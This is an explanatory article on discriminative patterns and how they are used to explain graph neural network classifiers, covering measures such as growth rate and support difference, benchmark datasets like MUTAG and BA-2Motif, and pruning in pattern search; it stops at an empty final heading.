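# Explaining a classifier by patterns found in one class and not in another

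## Classes, patterns and what a classifier's explanation claims

A discriminative pattern is a part that occurs often in the instances of one class and rarely in those of another. It may be a small group of atoms in a collection of molecules, a phrase in a collection of reviews, or a combination of values, such as "smoker" and "over 60", in a table of patients. Data miners look for such patterns to describe how two groups differ. Researchers also use them to explain why a machine learning model puts an instance in one class and not the other. This is a stronger claim, because a pattern can correctly describe how two groups differ even if the model doesn't use it.

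A classifier is a function that takes an instance and returns a class, called the predicted label. The class the instance actually belongs to is its true label. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which presents an early method for explaining neural networks that work on graphs, distinguishes the function that gives the true label from the trained model that approximates it on new cases. The two labels are easy to confuse because they agree wherever the model is right.

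### Containing a pattern

A table row contains a pattern if it meets all of the pattern's conditions, which can be checked by reading the row. For example, the row "smoker, aged 64, female" contains the pattern "smoker and over 60". A sentence contains the phrase "not worth" if those two words appear side by side.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, with types such as carbon or oxygen, and the edges are bonds, with types such as single or double. In *Pattern-Based Graph Classification*, Potin, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) define a pattern of a graph as any graph isomorphic to one of its subgraphs. This means that each node of the pattern can be matched to a different node of the same type in the larger graph, so that every edge of the pattern corresponds to an edge of the same type. The position of the nodes in a drawing doesn't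 matter.

A graph with five nodes, A to E, can be drawn as a house. The edges A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A form a square, and the edges A–E and B–E form the roof. This graph contains a triangle (A, B, E). It also contains a ring of five nodes, E–B–C–D–A–E, if we ignore the edge A–B that cuts across it. Under a stricter notion, the induced subgraph, every edge between the chosen nodes counts, so the house contains no five-node ring.

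The support of a pattern in a class is the share of that class's instances that contain it. If 30 of the 200 molecules in a class contain a fragment, its support is 0.15, and a molecule with four copies counts once. Potin and colleagues use the number of graphs instead of the share, and they note that pattern miners use the word both ways. Growth rate is the support in one class divided by the support in the other. Many other measures of how well a pattern separates two classes are also calculated from support.

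### How a graph neural network reaches a prediction

Most of the models in this literature are graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN starts with a vector of numbers for every node, which for a molecule usually encodes the type of atom. Each layer computes a message for each pair of neighbours from their current vectors and combines the messages arriving at each node, for example by adding or averaging them. It then computes the node's new vector from the combined message and the old vector. After one layer, the vector of a nitrogen atom reflects the atoms bonded to it, and each further layer extends this reach by one bond. To classify a whole graph, the GNN pools all the node vectors into one, often by summing them, and a final step turns the result into a probability for each class.

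The network never explicitly checks whether the graph contains a given subgraph. A group of atoms affects the vectors of its own nodes and of those nearby, and pooling combines these vectors with those from the rest of the molecule. The presence of a pattern in a graph therefore does not show that the network uses it.

### MUTAG and BA-2Motif

Two datasets come up often. The older, MUTAG, contains the 188 compounds that Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues modelled in *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds* (1991). They collected published results of the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, counts 125 of these compounds with high mutagenic activity and 63 with little or none.

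Chemists suspect two structures of making molecules mutagenic. One is a nitro group (NO2), a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, attached to a carbon ring. The other is a set of carbon rings fused along shared bonds. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *D4Explainer* that molecules with three or more fused rings are more likely to be mutagenic than those with one or two.

All 188 molecules in MUTAG are nitro compounds, however, so the nitro group has support 1 in both classes. Its presence alone can't distinguish the classes, although the number of nitro groups or their position might.

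The name "MUTAG" is also used for two different datasets. Ying and colleagues describe it as 4,337 molecules, as do Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, but those molecules are the Mutagenicity dataset. *Molecular Representation Learning via Heterogeneous Motif Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists MUTAG, from Debnath's group, separately from Mutagenicity, which comes from a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. Not all the molecules in Mutagenicity contain a nitro group, so findings about nitro groups in one dataset need not hold in the other.

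Luo and colleagues built the other recurring dataset, BA-2Motif. Each graph starts from a random base that follows the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. They added either the house described above or a five-node ring to this base, and that motif determines the graph's true label. The dataset has 1,000 graphs, half with each motif (Luo and colleagues give 800 in their text but 1,000 in their statistics, and later users have 1,000). A large part of its appeal is that using it requires no debate about chemistry.

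Even so, the two motifs overlap, because every house contains a five-node ring. Under the ordinary definition of containment, the ring therefore occurs in all 1,000 graphs. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) introduces a variant with a house and a three-by-three grid for this reason. The house distinguishes the classes much better than the ring. As long as no random base contains a house, it has support 1 in its own class and 0 in the other. Such a pattern is called a jumping emerging pattern, or jumping pattern for short.

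### Three things that "explains the class" can mean

The statement that the nitro group explains the class "mutagen" can mean any of three things. The pattern may separate the true labels, meaning that its support differs markedly between actual mutagens and non-mutagens. It may separate the model's predictions, meaning that its support differs markedly between the molecules the model classifies as mutagens and those it classifies as harmless. Or the model's computation may depend on the pattern, so that changing only the pattern changes the output. In this third case, the pattern may be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it, or the reverse.

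For true labels, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, give the counts for a nitro group on a benzene ring in the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity:

| True label | With benzene-NO2 | Without | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagen | 448 | 1,953 | 18.7% |
| Non-mutagen | 83 | 1,853 | 4.3% |

The pattern is more than four times as common among mutagens as among non-mutagens, so it separates the true labels to a useful degree, but four in five mutagens lack it. Tan and colleagues nevertheless call it the only discriminative motif in the dataset. For their experiments, they kept only the mutagens that have it and the non-mutagens that lack it, 2,301 molecules in total. The pattern separates the labels perfectly in this reduced set, but only because of how they selected the molecules.

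Researchers disagree about which groups belong on the list. Luo and colleagues treat both NO2 and the amino group, NH2, as the true motifs of the mutagens, and *NICE* (2026) still uses both as ground truth. Tan and colleagues object that amino groups need metabolic activation to reach full potency, that the underlying tests left this activation out, and that NH2 hardly correlates with the labels. The low correlation is the stronger objection, because the activation argument relies on the 1991 paper, which describes the 188 compounds and not the 4,337. According to *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026), mutagenicity often depends on the structure around an alerting group as well as on the group itself.

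Suppose a badly trained model classifies every molecule in Mutagenicity as a mutagen. The nitro group still separates the true labels exactly as in the table, but it gives no information about the predictions, which are all the same. Milder versions of this failure happen in practice. For BA-2Motif, where the motif determines the true label, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* lists accuracies of 97% and 100% for two kinds of GNN, but 41% for a third, the graph attention network, which is no better than guessing. A likely reason is that attention networks take weighted averages over neighbours. If all nodes start with identical vectors, averaging gives the same vector everywhere, and the network can't detect the shape of the graph. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also starts every node at the same value, but it uses a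 graph isomorphism network, a type of GNN that sums over neighbours, and gets 100% accuracy on the test graphs.

A model that does learn the nitro pattern can still depart from the labels. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) cite Kazius and colleagues' finding that 87% of molecules with an aromatic nitro group are mutagens. Their own GNN classifies 94.6% of the 669 molecules with the motif as mutagenic. This is almost eight points higher, which suggests that the model classifies some harmless nitro compounds as mutagens because they contain the motif. Bechtoldt and Bender instead present the result as the model mirroring the chemistry. The gap is approximate because the number of molecules with the motif depends on how one matches it (the table above has 531).

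People most often skip the step from a model's predictions to its computation. A dataset might contain 100 molecules with a nitro group, 90 of which also have three fused rings, and 100 molecules without a nitro group, 10 of which have such rings. A model that responds only to fused rings will call 90 of the nitro compounds mutagens and 10 of the others. The nitro group then has support 0.9 among predicted mutagens and 0.1 among predicted non-mutagens, which looks like an excellent explanation even though replacing every nitro group with a hydrogen atom would not change any prediction.

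BA-2Motif may offer a similar shortcut. Its graphs average 25 nodes and 25.48 edges. If the random bases have no cycles of their own, a graph with a house has 26 edges and a graph with a ring has 25, which would give about that average. A network that sums over nodes could then classify every graph correctly by counting edges, without representing a house.

Finding out whether a computation depends on a pattern requires an intervention. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a controlled test on a GNN trained on MUTAG. The test used six sets of 1,000 graphs, each set with a fixed number of nitro groups and all other settings equal. The GNN's confidence in "mutagen" rose steadily with the number of nitro groups, and with few groups it tended to predict "non-mutagen". This is decent evidence of dependence, even though the presence of a nitro group doesn't separate the true labels in this dataset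 at all. So the claim about computation can hold where the claim about labels fails, as well as the other way round.

Bechtoldt and Bender used a method that edits a molecule until the prediction flips. They applied it to 116 molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset that had the benzene-nitro motif and that the GNN classified as mutagenic. The prediction flipped for 115 of them, and 93.0% of the edited molecules had changes in the motif. That percentage is less informative than it seems, because edits would often change the motif by chance. The motif has nine bonds, and in the method's general run on this dataset, the number of bonds added and removed was about a third of the original number. A fairer test would compare the rate with the rate for another nine-bond part of the same molecules.

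### One prediction or a whole class

An instance-level explanation accounts for one prediction and does not, by itself, show how the model treats other inputs. Ying and colleagues search for the small subgraph and few node features that best preserve the model's prediction for a given graph. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* instead masks chemical fragments one at a time. In one example compound, the nitro, amino and quinone groups push the prediction towards toxic, while the carboxyl group pushes it the other way.

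A class-level explanation describes what generally leads a model to predict a class. In *XGNN*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) start from a single carbon atom and grow graphs that a GNN trained on MUTAG assigns to the chosen class. The graphs for "mutagenic" contained carbon rings and nitro groups. Those for "non-mutagenic" contained a lot of chlorine, and combining chlorine with bromine and fluorine always led to that prediction. They point out that this may reflect a flaw in the GNN rather than a fact about chemistry. The generated graphs obey only a simple valency rule and need not be real compounds, so they show what drives the model's output but not how often real molecules trigger it.

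A part that is common to both classes can be essential to a particular prediction, so an explanation of a prediction should not be judged as if it were an explanation of the classes. Luo and colleagues fault GNNExplainer for highlighting carbon rings in a mutagen, because such rings occur in both classes and so don't discriminate between them. That is right as a statement about the classes, but the GNN's response to the nitro group may still depend on the ring. In one of Bechtoldt and Bender's examples, the prediction flips when the nitro group moves from the aromatic ring to a non-aromatic position, although the molecule loses only the connection between the two.

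A single explanation may not fit a whole class, because graphs may belong to the class for different reasons. *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows one group of molecules in which only the mutagens have fused rings, and another in which a nitro group on a carbon ring distinguishes the mutagens. It therefore lets the user pick a group of graphs and look for the substructure whose frequency best tracks the GNN's predictions within that group. Fewer than one in five of the mutagens in the Mutagenicity dataset contain benzene-NO2, so some division of this kind seems hard to avoid.

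## When a pattern distinguishes two classes

The benzene-nitro group in the Mutagenicity dataset has a growth rate of 4.4, but its support differs by only 14 percentage points between the two classes. Whether it counts as a good discriminative pattern depends on which number one uses. Data miners working with tabular data faced the same choice in the 1990s, and three groups dealt with it separately, each with its own vocabulary.

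### Emerging patterns, contrast sets and subgroups

*Efficient Mining of Emerging Patterns* (Dong and Li, 1999) defines an emerging pattern as a set of items that is significantly more common in one dataset than in another. The datasets can be two classes, or records of the same thing from two periods. The user makes "significantly" precise by setting a threshold above 1 and keeping the patterns whose growth rate reaches it (*SCR-Apriori for Mining 'Sets of Contrasting Rules'*, 2019). The benzene-nitro group would qualify at a threshold of 4 but not at 5. Dong and Li thought that experts could learn something new from patterns with supports of only 1% to 20%, even in fields they knew well.

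The growth rate of a jumping pattern has a zero in the denominator and by convention counts as infinite. Dong, Li and Zhang (1999) devoted a separate paper to these patterns, *Discovering Jumping Emerging Patterns and Experiments on Real Datasets*. Under the definition in *Efficient Constrained Pattern Mining Using Dynamic Item Ordering for Explainable Classification* (2020), a pattern counts as jumping even if it occurs in only one instance of one class, as long as it occurs in no instance of the other.

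Bay and Pazzani introduced contrast sets, which are combinations of attribute values whose frequency differs meaningfully between groups. A contrast set must pass a statistical test, and its support must differ between groups by more than a minimum that the user chooses.

Subgroup discovery looks for large parts of a population in which one property of interest, such as a disease, is unusually common or rare. *SubROC* (2025) gives "female and in her twenties" as an example of a subgroup description. A description can also include numeric ranges. An example in *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) combines an age between 36 and 63 with ranges for cholesterol level and maximum heart rate.

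In *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009) argue that contrast set mining, emerging pattern mining and subgroup discovery are the same task under different names. All three look for rules of the form "if an instance contains this pattern, it tends to belong to this class", and the survey shows how their terms correspond. But contrast set researchers worried most about false discoveries, emerging pattern researchers mainly built classifiers, and subgroup researchers wanted a few patterns that cover a lot of the data. More recent work, such as *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025), still treats the three as closely related.

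### Fourteen people and one question

Kralj Novak and colleagues compare the traditions on a small artificial survey, in which nine people approve of some issue and five don't:

| Education | Marital status | Sex | Children | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Single | Male | No | No |
| Primary | Single | Male | Yes | No |
| Secondary | Single | Male | No | No |
| Secondary | Divorced | Male | Yes | No |
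| University | Divorced | Female | Yes | No |
| Primary | Married | Male | No | Yes |
| Secondary | Married | Male | Yes | Yes |
| University | Married | Female | Yes | Yes |
| Primary | Married | Female | No | Yes |
| University | Divorced | Female | No | Yes |
| Secondary | Divorced | Female | No | Yes |
| Secondary | Divorced | Male | No | Yes |
| University | Single | Female | No | Yes |
| Secondary | Single | Female | Yes | Yes |

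"Single and male" covers three of the five refusers and no approver. "Divorced with children" covers the other two refusers and no approver. "Married" covers four of the nine approvers and no refuser. Kralj Novak and colleagues present these three as the only jumping patterns that cover at least two people.

A recount shows more patterns that occur in only one class. "Female without children" covers four approvers and no refuser, as "married" does. "Divorced without children" covers three approvers and no refuser. Four other pairs of values that don't include "married", such as "single and female", each cover two people who gave the same answer.

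A filter probably removed the missing patterns. Kralj Novak and colleagues used a program called Magnum Opus, which by default also tests whether a pattern improves on its simpler parts. Six of the seven women approve, so four women picked at random would all approve with probability 3/7. The fact that all four childless women approve is therefore weak evidence that childlessness matters. This is a sensible reason to leave the pattern out, but the pattern still meets the definition.

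The other two traditions return different lists from the same table. The contrast sets include "male" and "single", which have exceptions. The subgroups include "university" and "divorced without children". Only "single and male" and "married" appear on all three lists.

### Four formulas

Let s₁ be the support of a pattern P in the class of interest C, and s₂ its support in the other class. Four common quality measures are:

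- Growth rate = s₁ / s₂
- Support difference = s₁ − s₂ (or its absolute value, if either class may be the one with more)
- Weighted relative accuracy = p(P) × [p(C given P) − p(C)]
- Mutual information = the sum of p(a, c) × log₂[p(a, c) / (p(a) × p(c))] over the four combinations of a (pattern present or absent) and c (one class or the other)

Weighted relative accuracy, the usual measure in subgroup discovery, multiplies the share of all instances that contain the pattern by how much the pattern raises the probability of the class. For "single and male", this is 3/14 × (1 − 5/14), or 0.138. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing whether an instance contains the pattern reduces uncertainty about the class.

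| Pattern | Typical answer | s₁ | s₂ | Growth rate | Support difference | Weighted relative accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single and male | No | 3/5 | 0/9 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.138 | 0.40 |
| Male | No | 4/5 | 3/9 | 2.4 | 0.47 | 0.107 | 0.15 |
| Divorced with children | No | 2/5 | 0/9 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.092 | 0.24 |
| Female | Yes | 6/9 | 1/5 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 0.107 | 0.15 |
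| Married | Yes | 4/9 | 0/5 | infinite | 0.44 | 0.102 | 0.23 |
| Female without children | Yes | 4/9 | 0/5 | infinite | 0.44 | 0.102 | 0.23 |

Support difference and weighted relative accuracy put the patterns in the same order, and Kralj Novak and colleagues prove that they always do. The proof takes a few lines of algebra:

```
p(P) × [p(C given P) − p(C)]
  = p(P and C) − p(C) × p(P)
  = p(P and C) − p(C) × [p(P and C) + p(P and not C)]
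  = p(not C) × p(P and C) − p(C) × p(P and not C)
  = p(C) × p(not C) × (s₁ − s₂)
```

The two factors in front depend only on the sizes of the classes, so they are the same for every pattern in a dataset. A contrast set miner who maximises support difference and a subgroup miner who maximises weighted relative accuracy will therefore pick the same pattern.

### Coverage against precision

Kralj Novak and colleagues conclude that the measures in all three traditions trade off coverage, the number of instances that contain the pattern, against precision, the share of those instances that belong to the class. Weighted relative accuracy, for example, multiplies a term for coverage by a term for precision.

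Growth rate is an odd case, as they acknowledge, because it ignores coverage. With two classes of equal size, a growth rate of 4 always means a precision of 80%, whether the pattern covers five instances or five thousand. Growth rate fits their account only as the extreme setting of a more general measure from subgroup discovery, p / (n + g), where p and n are the numbers of covered instances inside and outside the class and the user chooses g. At g = 0, this measure ranks patterns exactly as growth rate does, and larger values of g favour patterns with more coverage. In the survey, "divorced with children" scores 2 / g and "male" scores 4 / (3 + g), so "male" ranks higher once g exceeds 3.

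The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Kralj Novak and colleagues compare a pattern with supports of 10% in one class and 1% in the other to a pattern with supports of 70% and 10%. The rarer pattern has the higher growth rate, 10 against 7, but the common one has the larger support difference, 60 percentage points against 9. The common pattern also has higher mutual information, about 0.30 bits against 0.03 if the classes are equal in size. The rarer pattern makes a slightly more reliable rule, but it covers only 10% of the first class, so the common one is better for explaining that class as a whole.

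Mutual information and support difference don't always rank patterns the same way. In the survey, "divorced with children" has much higher mutual information than "male" but a smaller support difference.

Growth rate also can't rank jumping patterns, because it is infinite for all of them. "Married" gets the same score as a pattern that describes one person.

### Comparing 38 measures on graphs

The literature has many more formulas than these four. Potin and colleagues collected 38 and compared them on eight graph datasets, including MUTAG, with between 188 and 4,337 graphs each. Most of the datasets are chemical, but one contains public procurement contracts and another contains film casts. They balanced the classes, mined thousands of subgraphs from each dataset, and ranked the subgraphs with each formula. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the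 top-ranked subgraphs. The classifier's only input for each graph is a row of ones and zeros that record which of these subgraphs it contains.

They judged the rankings against a gold standard built from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are patterns, and the winnings are the classifier's performance. A pattern's Shapley value is the change in performance when it is added to the classifier, averaged over all possible orders of adding the patterns one at a time. Calculating this exactly is infeasible with thousands of patterns, so they used an approximation.

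Another problem was that many subgraphs occur in exactly the same graphs. Every measure must give these subgraphs the same score, so their order within a ranking is arbitrary. Potin and colleagues therefore grouped them and kept one from each group. This removed 92% of the patterns in MUTAG, leaving about 270 of 3,408. It removed 63% in PTC, a toxicity dataset, and 44% in the procurement data, but between 4% and 16% in three datasets where they had mined only the more frequent subgraphs.

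This matters for explanation as well as computing time. If two fragments occur in exactly the same molecules, the labels can't show which of them is responsible for the class. Reporting only one fragment from such a group is therefore an arbitrary choice, and in MUTAG the groups average about 12 fragments.

Potin and colleagues also tried merging subgraphs that occur in nearly the same graphs, and they suggest allowing differences in up to about 20% of a dataset's graphs. Merging improved classification on MUTAG and PTC. On two other datasets, classification got worse as soon as they allowed any difference, so 20% seems too high as a general rule.

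Two of the properties used to describe the measures help to explain the results. A measure has contrastivity if, when two patterns have equal support in the positive class, it always gives a higher score to the one with less support in the negative class. It has jumpiness if, when two patterns occur only in the positive class, it always gives a higher score to the more frequent one. Of these two properties, growth rate has only contrastivity, plain support in the positive class has only jumpiness, and support difference has both.

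Many of the 38 measures were duplicates too. Within each of six blocks, the measures gave identical rankings on every dataset, so only 21 measures were really different. The largest block contains ten, including growth rate, precision, and lift, a popular measure from shopping-basket analysis.

Absolute support difference and plain support did well on all the datasets. Growth rate was not among the best measures. On MUTAG, its list shared no patterns with the gold standard until it included almost half of the patterns, whereas plain support's list began to overlap at around 20%. Potin and colleagues attribute this to growth rate's lack of jumpiness: the patterns it ranks highest each cover only a few graphs. Excex, a lesser-known measure, did worst. It also lacks jumpiness and gives unstable scores to rare patterns.

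Signed support difference and weighted relative accuracy did worse than absolute support difference because they rank patterns typical of the negative class last, although a classifier can use those patterns just as well. This isn't a problem if the aim is to describe the positive class.

Potin and colleagues also say that information gain, which many researchers use, did poorly. Their formula for it compares the probability of the class given the pattern with the overall probability of the class, and it ranks patterns exactly as growth rate does. In work on decision trees, "information gain" usually means mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the class. Potin and colleagues tested mutual information separately, and on some datasets it was good at finding the top patterns, so the poor result is not a reason to avoid the decision-tree version.

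The gold standard also has limits. On the film dataset, one measure produced a better classifier than the gold standard, although their rankings had little in common. More importantly, the comparison favors patterns that help a support vector machine, which are not necessarily the ones that best explain a class.

### Patterns in one instance, and patterns in nearly all

The definition of a jumping pattern allows many uninformative patterns. No two people in the survey have the same four values, so each person's full description is a jumping pattern. For example, "divorced man with secondary education and no children" fits one approver and no refuser. Similarly, a whole molecule counts as a subgraph of itself, so every molecule in a dataset is a jumping pattern for its own class unless the other class contains the same molecule, alone or inside a larger one. Listing the members of a class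 would then count as a perfect explanation of it. Support difference gives such patterns low scores, and a minimum support removes them, but how high the minimum should be depends on how easily a pattern could arise by chance.

At the other extreme, some patterns occur in nearly every instance. The nitro group has support 1 in both classes of MUTAG, so its growth rate is 1, and its support difference and mutual information are 0. These values correctly show that it doesn't distinguish the classes, but plain support gives it the highest possible score. Plain support was still one of the two best measures in the comparison above, probably because a useless feature does little harm to a support vector machine, which can learn to give it no weight. A person who reads the list as an explanation could mistake the nitro group for a difference between the classes.

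A pattern that separates the classes can also include parts common to both. In *Characterizing Discriminative Patterns*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2011) give an example of two items with support differences of 0.6 and 0, which together still have a difference of 0.5. They call the first item the driver and the second the passenger. One can detect passengers by calculating the pattern's improvement, which is its mutual information minus that of its best part. A pattern with a passenger has little or no improvement.

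However, a lack of improvement doesn't always mean the pattern contains a passenger. In another of their examples, three items have support differences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, and together they reach 0.7. Each item separates the classes on its own, so the pattern may reflect something real they share, such as a group of genes that work together.

Clean patterns of either kind can be rare. In a medical dataset called Hepatic, Fang and colleagues found 3,144 patterns with substantial mutual information. Only 22 had parts that each distinguished the classes about as well as the whole pattern, or a whole that did clearly better than any part. The others contained passengers (parts that contribute little) or mixed the two kinds.

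### Classes with no shared pattern

The five refusers in the survey have no attribute value in common. "Male" comes closest, but one refuser is a woman. Two patterns cover all five without overlap, since three are single men and two are divorced people with children. The approvers also divide without overlap into four married people, three divorced people without children, and two single women.

No single pattern both covers most of the approvers and has no exceptions. The same seems to be true of the mutagens in the Mutagenicity dataset, most of which lack the benzene-nitro group. For classes like these, one has to judge patterns as a set, by how much of the class they cover together.

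Filtering patterns individually may produce a short list of well-supported patterns that leaves much of a class unexplained. The only pattern for approvers on the survey's list of jumping patterns is "married", which leaves five of the nine approvers without an explanation. Kralj Novak and colleagues say that rule learners built for prediction often keep a pattern such as "divorced without children" for completeness, while some descriptive methods assess each pattern on its own merits. A complete list, however, may include some flukes.

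### Parity

Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If all four settings are equally common, "switch 1 is up" has support 0.5 both when the lamp is on and when it is off. Its growth rate is 1, and its support difference and mutual information are 0, the same values as for a pattern unrelated to the class. This holds for every other single condition too. The pair "switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down" has support 0.5 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, so it is a jumping pattern, even though neither condition alone distinguishes the classes.

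So the definition works well here, but a search might miss the pattern. A method that builds patterns by extending the best single conditions would start with either switch only by chance. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that decision trees that greedily choose one split at a time do badly on this rule when there are many irrelevant features.

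The problem grows with the number of switches that matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes a light bulb with n switches, where flipping any one of k of them always turns the bulb on or off. Someone who knows all but one of the k positions still has only even odds of guessing whether the bulb is on. A pattern that fixes all k positions is a jumping pattern, but its support in its class is only 1/2^(k−1). This is a quarter for three switches and less than 1% for eight, which is below the minimum support in many searches.

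An ordinary subgraph miner can't express the absence of a fragment, so it can fail to find a pattern that distinguishes a class. Suppose a molecule is toxic if it contains exactly one of two fragments, X and Y, and all four combinations are equally common. X occurs in half of the toxic molecules and half of the harmless ones, and so does Y. X and Y together occur in half of the harmless molecules and in no toxic ones. But no combination of the two fragments distinguishes the toxic molecules, because "X without Y" is not a fragment that a molecule can contain. Tables avoid this problem by recording absence as a value, and some contrast set miners allow negated conditions.

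Testing features one at a time can also be misleading when it finds something. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) describes a test in which the class depended on the sign of the product of three variables. The data also included linear combinations of these variables. One-at-a-time testing picked out twelve variables that could be useful for prediction, but none of the three that determined the class.

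Fang and colleagues measured how common such effects are in real data. They define a pattern's synergy as its mutual information minus the largest total mutual information from any split of the pattern into separate parts. In a dataset on the survival of myeloma patients, two genetic variants had mutual information of 0.054 and 0.040 on their own and 0.107 together. This is only slightly more than their sum of 0.094, so the variants seem to contribute independently. Another pair in the same dataset had a synergy of 0.108, so most of its information about survival comes from the combination.

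Only four of 13 datasets had patterns with a synergy above 0.05. Three of these were genetic or gene-expression datasets, and the myeloma data had the most, with 16 of 62 discriminative patterns. The ten general-purpose tables had only one such pattern among them. This suggests that parity-like rules are rare in ordinary tables. But for eight of the datasets, the search left out patterns with support below 10%, so it would have missed a parity rule over four or more evenly split attributes.

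### More than two classes

All these measures compare two groups, so a dataset with more than two classes has to be divided into pairs of groups. One-against-rest comparison takes each class in turn and merges all the others into a single group. Pairwise comparison, also called round robin, compares every class with every other class. Ten classes require 10 one-against-rest comparisons or 45 pairwise ones. Subgroup discovery usually uses one-against-rest comparison, and contrast set mining uses pairwise comparison.

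Comparing a class with all the others combined can give a different result from comparing two classes directly. Suppose classes A, B and C have 100 instances each, and a pattern occurs in 60 instances of A, 60 of B and none of C. Against the rest, the pattern has a growth rate of 2 for both A and B, so it looks characteristic of each. But its growth rate between A and B is 1, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

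Comparing only two classes can also produce misleading patterns. In *CSM-SD*, Kralj Novak, Lavrač and colleagues (2009) studied 300 hospital patients, including 125 with embolic strokes, 80 with thrombotic strokes and 91 with normal brain scans. When they compared only the two kinds of stroke, one pattern for embolic stroke was being a smoker with a family history of stroke, no aspirin therapy and a diastolic blood pressure below 112.5. It covered 28 embolic patients and 4 thrombotic ones, a growth rate of about 4.5. Medically, however, it practically described healthy people with a family history of stroke.

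The pattern was in the data, but the comparison had left out the patients with normal scans, so it couldn't show whether the pattern was related to having a stroke. Kralj Novak and colleagues switched to one-against-rest comparison, which included those patients, and their medical expert preferred the results. Even then, the patients with normal scans had come to the hospital with serious neurological symptoms, so they weren't a healthy reference group.

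## Finding the patterns and ruling out chance

The survey of 14 people has only four attributes but allows 143 patterns. A pattern either fixes an attribute's value or ignores the attribute, which gives four options each for education and marital status and three each for sex and children. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, or 143 without the one that fixes nothing. Each additional yes/no attribute triples the number of combinations, so a table with 30 yes/no attributes has about 200 trillion patterns. Anyone searching that many needs a way to skip most of them and a way to recognise the ones that will turn up by chance.

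The problem is worse for graphs, because the number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. *Exact Subgraph Isomorphism Network for Predictive Graph Mining* (Kojima and Karasuyama, 2025) reports 1.13 million different subgraphs with at most ten edges in training graphs from ENZYMES, a collection of protein structures.

Testing whether a graph contains a given subgraph can also be slow. Ignoring atom and bond types, there are about 10¹⁴ ways to place a ten-atom fragment on a 30-atom molecule. Checking the types rules out nearly all of these early, so the test is usually quick for molecules. But the general problem is NP-complete (*gSpan*, Yan and Han, 2002), meaning that a proposed match is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds matches quickly for every pair of graphs.

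Even in a table, where checking a row is trivial, finding the best pattern is hard. Morishita and Sese (2000), in *Traversing Itemset Lattices with Statistical Metric Pruning*, prove that finding the combination of items with the highest chi-squared value, a standard measure of association, is NP-hard if the combination can be any size. No trick is therefore likely to make the search fast on every dataset, but some work well on most.

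### What an extension can score at best

Adding a condition to a pattern never raises its support, because every instance that contains the longer pattern also contains the shorter one. So if "divorced" is too rare, every pattern that includes "divorced" is too rare as well, and a search for frequent patterns can skip them all.

A pattern's discriminative score can rise when a condition is added. For the answer "no", the support difference is 0.47 for "male" and 0.38 for "single", but 0.60 for "single and male". A search that dropped "single" for its low score would never reach "single and male". Setting a minimum support helps only partly. Morishita and Sese note that a low threshold lets through many irrelevant patterns and a high one may lose relevant ones.

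The search can use an upper bound on how well a pattern's extensions could score. Suppose a pattern has support s₁ in the class of interest and s₂ in the other. The best possible extension would keep every instance the pattern matches in the class of interest and lose every one in the other, giving a support difference of s₁ − 0 = s₁. So s₁ is an upper bound for the whole branch, meaning the pattern and everything that extends it. If a pattern elsewhere already scores s₁ or more, the search can skip the branch.

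For measures that reward a difference in either direction, the bound is the larger of f(s₁, 0) and f(0, s₂), where f is the measure. Morishita and Sese prove this for chi-squared, using its convexity. The supports of all extensions lie in a rectangle with corners (0, 0), (s₁, 0), (0, s₂) and (s₁, s₂), and a convex function on a rectangle is highest at a corner. A pattern at (0, 0) occurs nowhere and scores zero, and they show that the pattern itself, at (s₁, s₂), never scores higher than both of the remaining corners. The same argument works for mutual information.

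In the survey, the search can start by scoring the ten single conditions for "no". "Male" scores highest, at 0.47, and its bound is 0.8 because four of the five refusers are men. "Single" and "with children" each cover three refusers, so their bound is 0.6. All other conditions cover at most two, so no pattern that includes one of them can score above 0.4, which is less than "male" scores alone. Only "male", "single" and "with children" can therefore appear in the best pattern, which leaves three pairs to score.

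One of these pairs is "single and male", which scores 0.6. The search can now drop every branch whose starting pattern covers three refusers or fewer, since nothing in it can score above 0.6. Among the one-condition patterns, only "male" still has a higher bound, and every extension of "male" covers at most three refusers. So no pattern scores higher than "single and male", and the search established this by scoring 13 of the 143 possible patterns.

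The savings can be much larger. Morishita and Sese tested their method on artificial data with 1,000 items and 5,000 records. After the first round, 522 items remained, which form 135,981 possible pairs. Only three pairs survived the next round, and these combined into a single triple. But they had planted a strong pattern, which let the search find a high score early. If no pattern distinguishes the classes well, the bound rules out far fewer combinations. Nijssen, Guns and De Raedt later derived a tighter bound for this kind of data, and their method ran orders of magnitude faster than several alternatives.

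### An exact search through subgraphs

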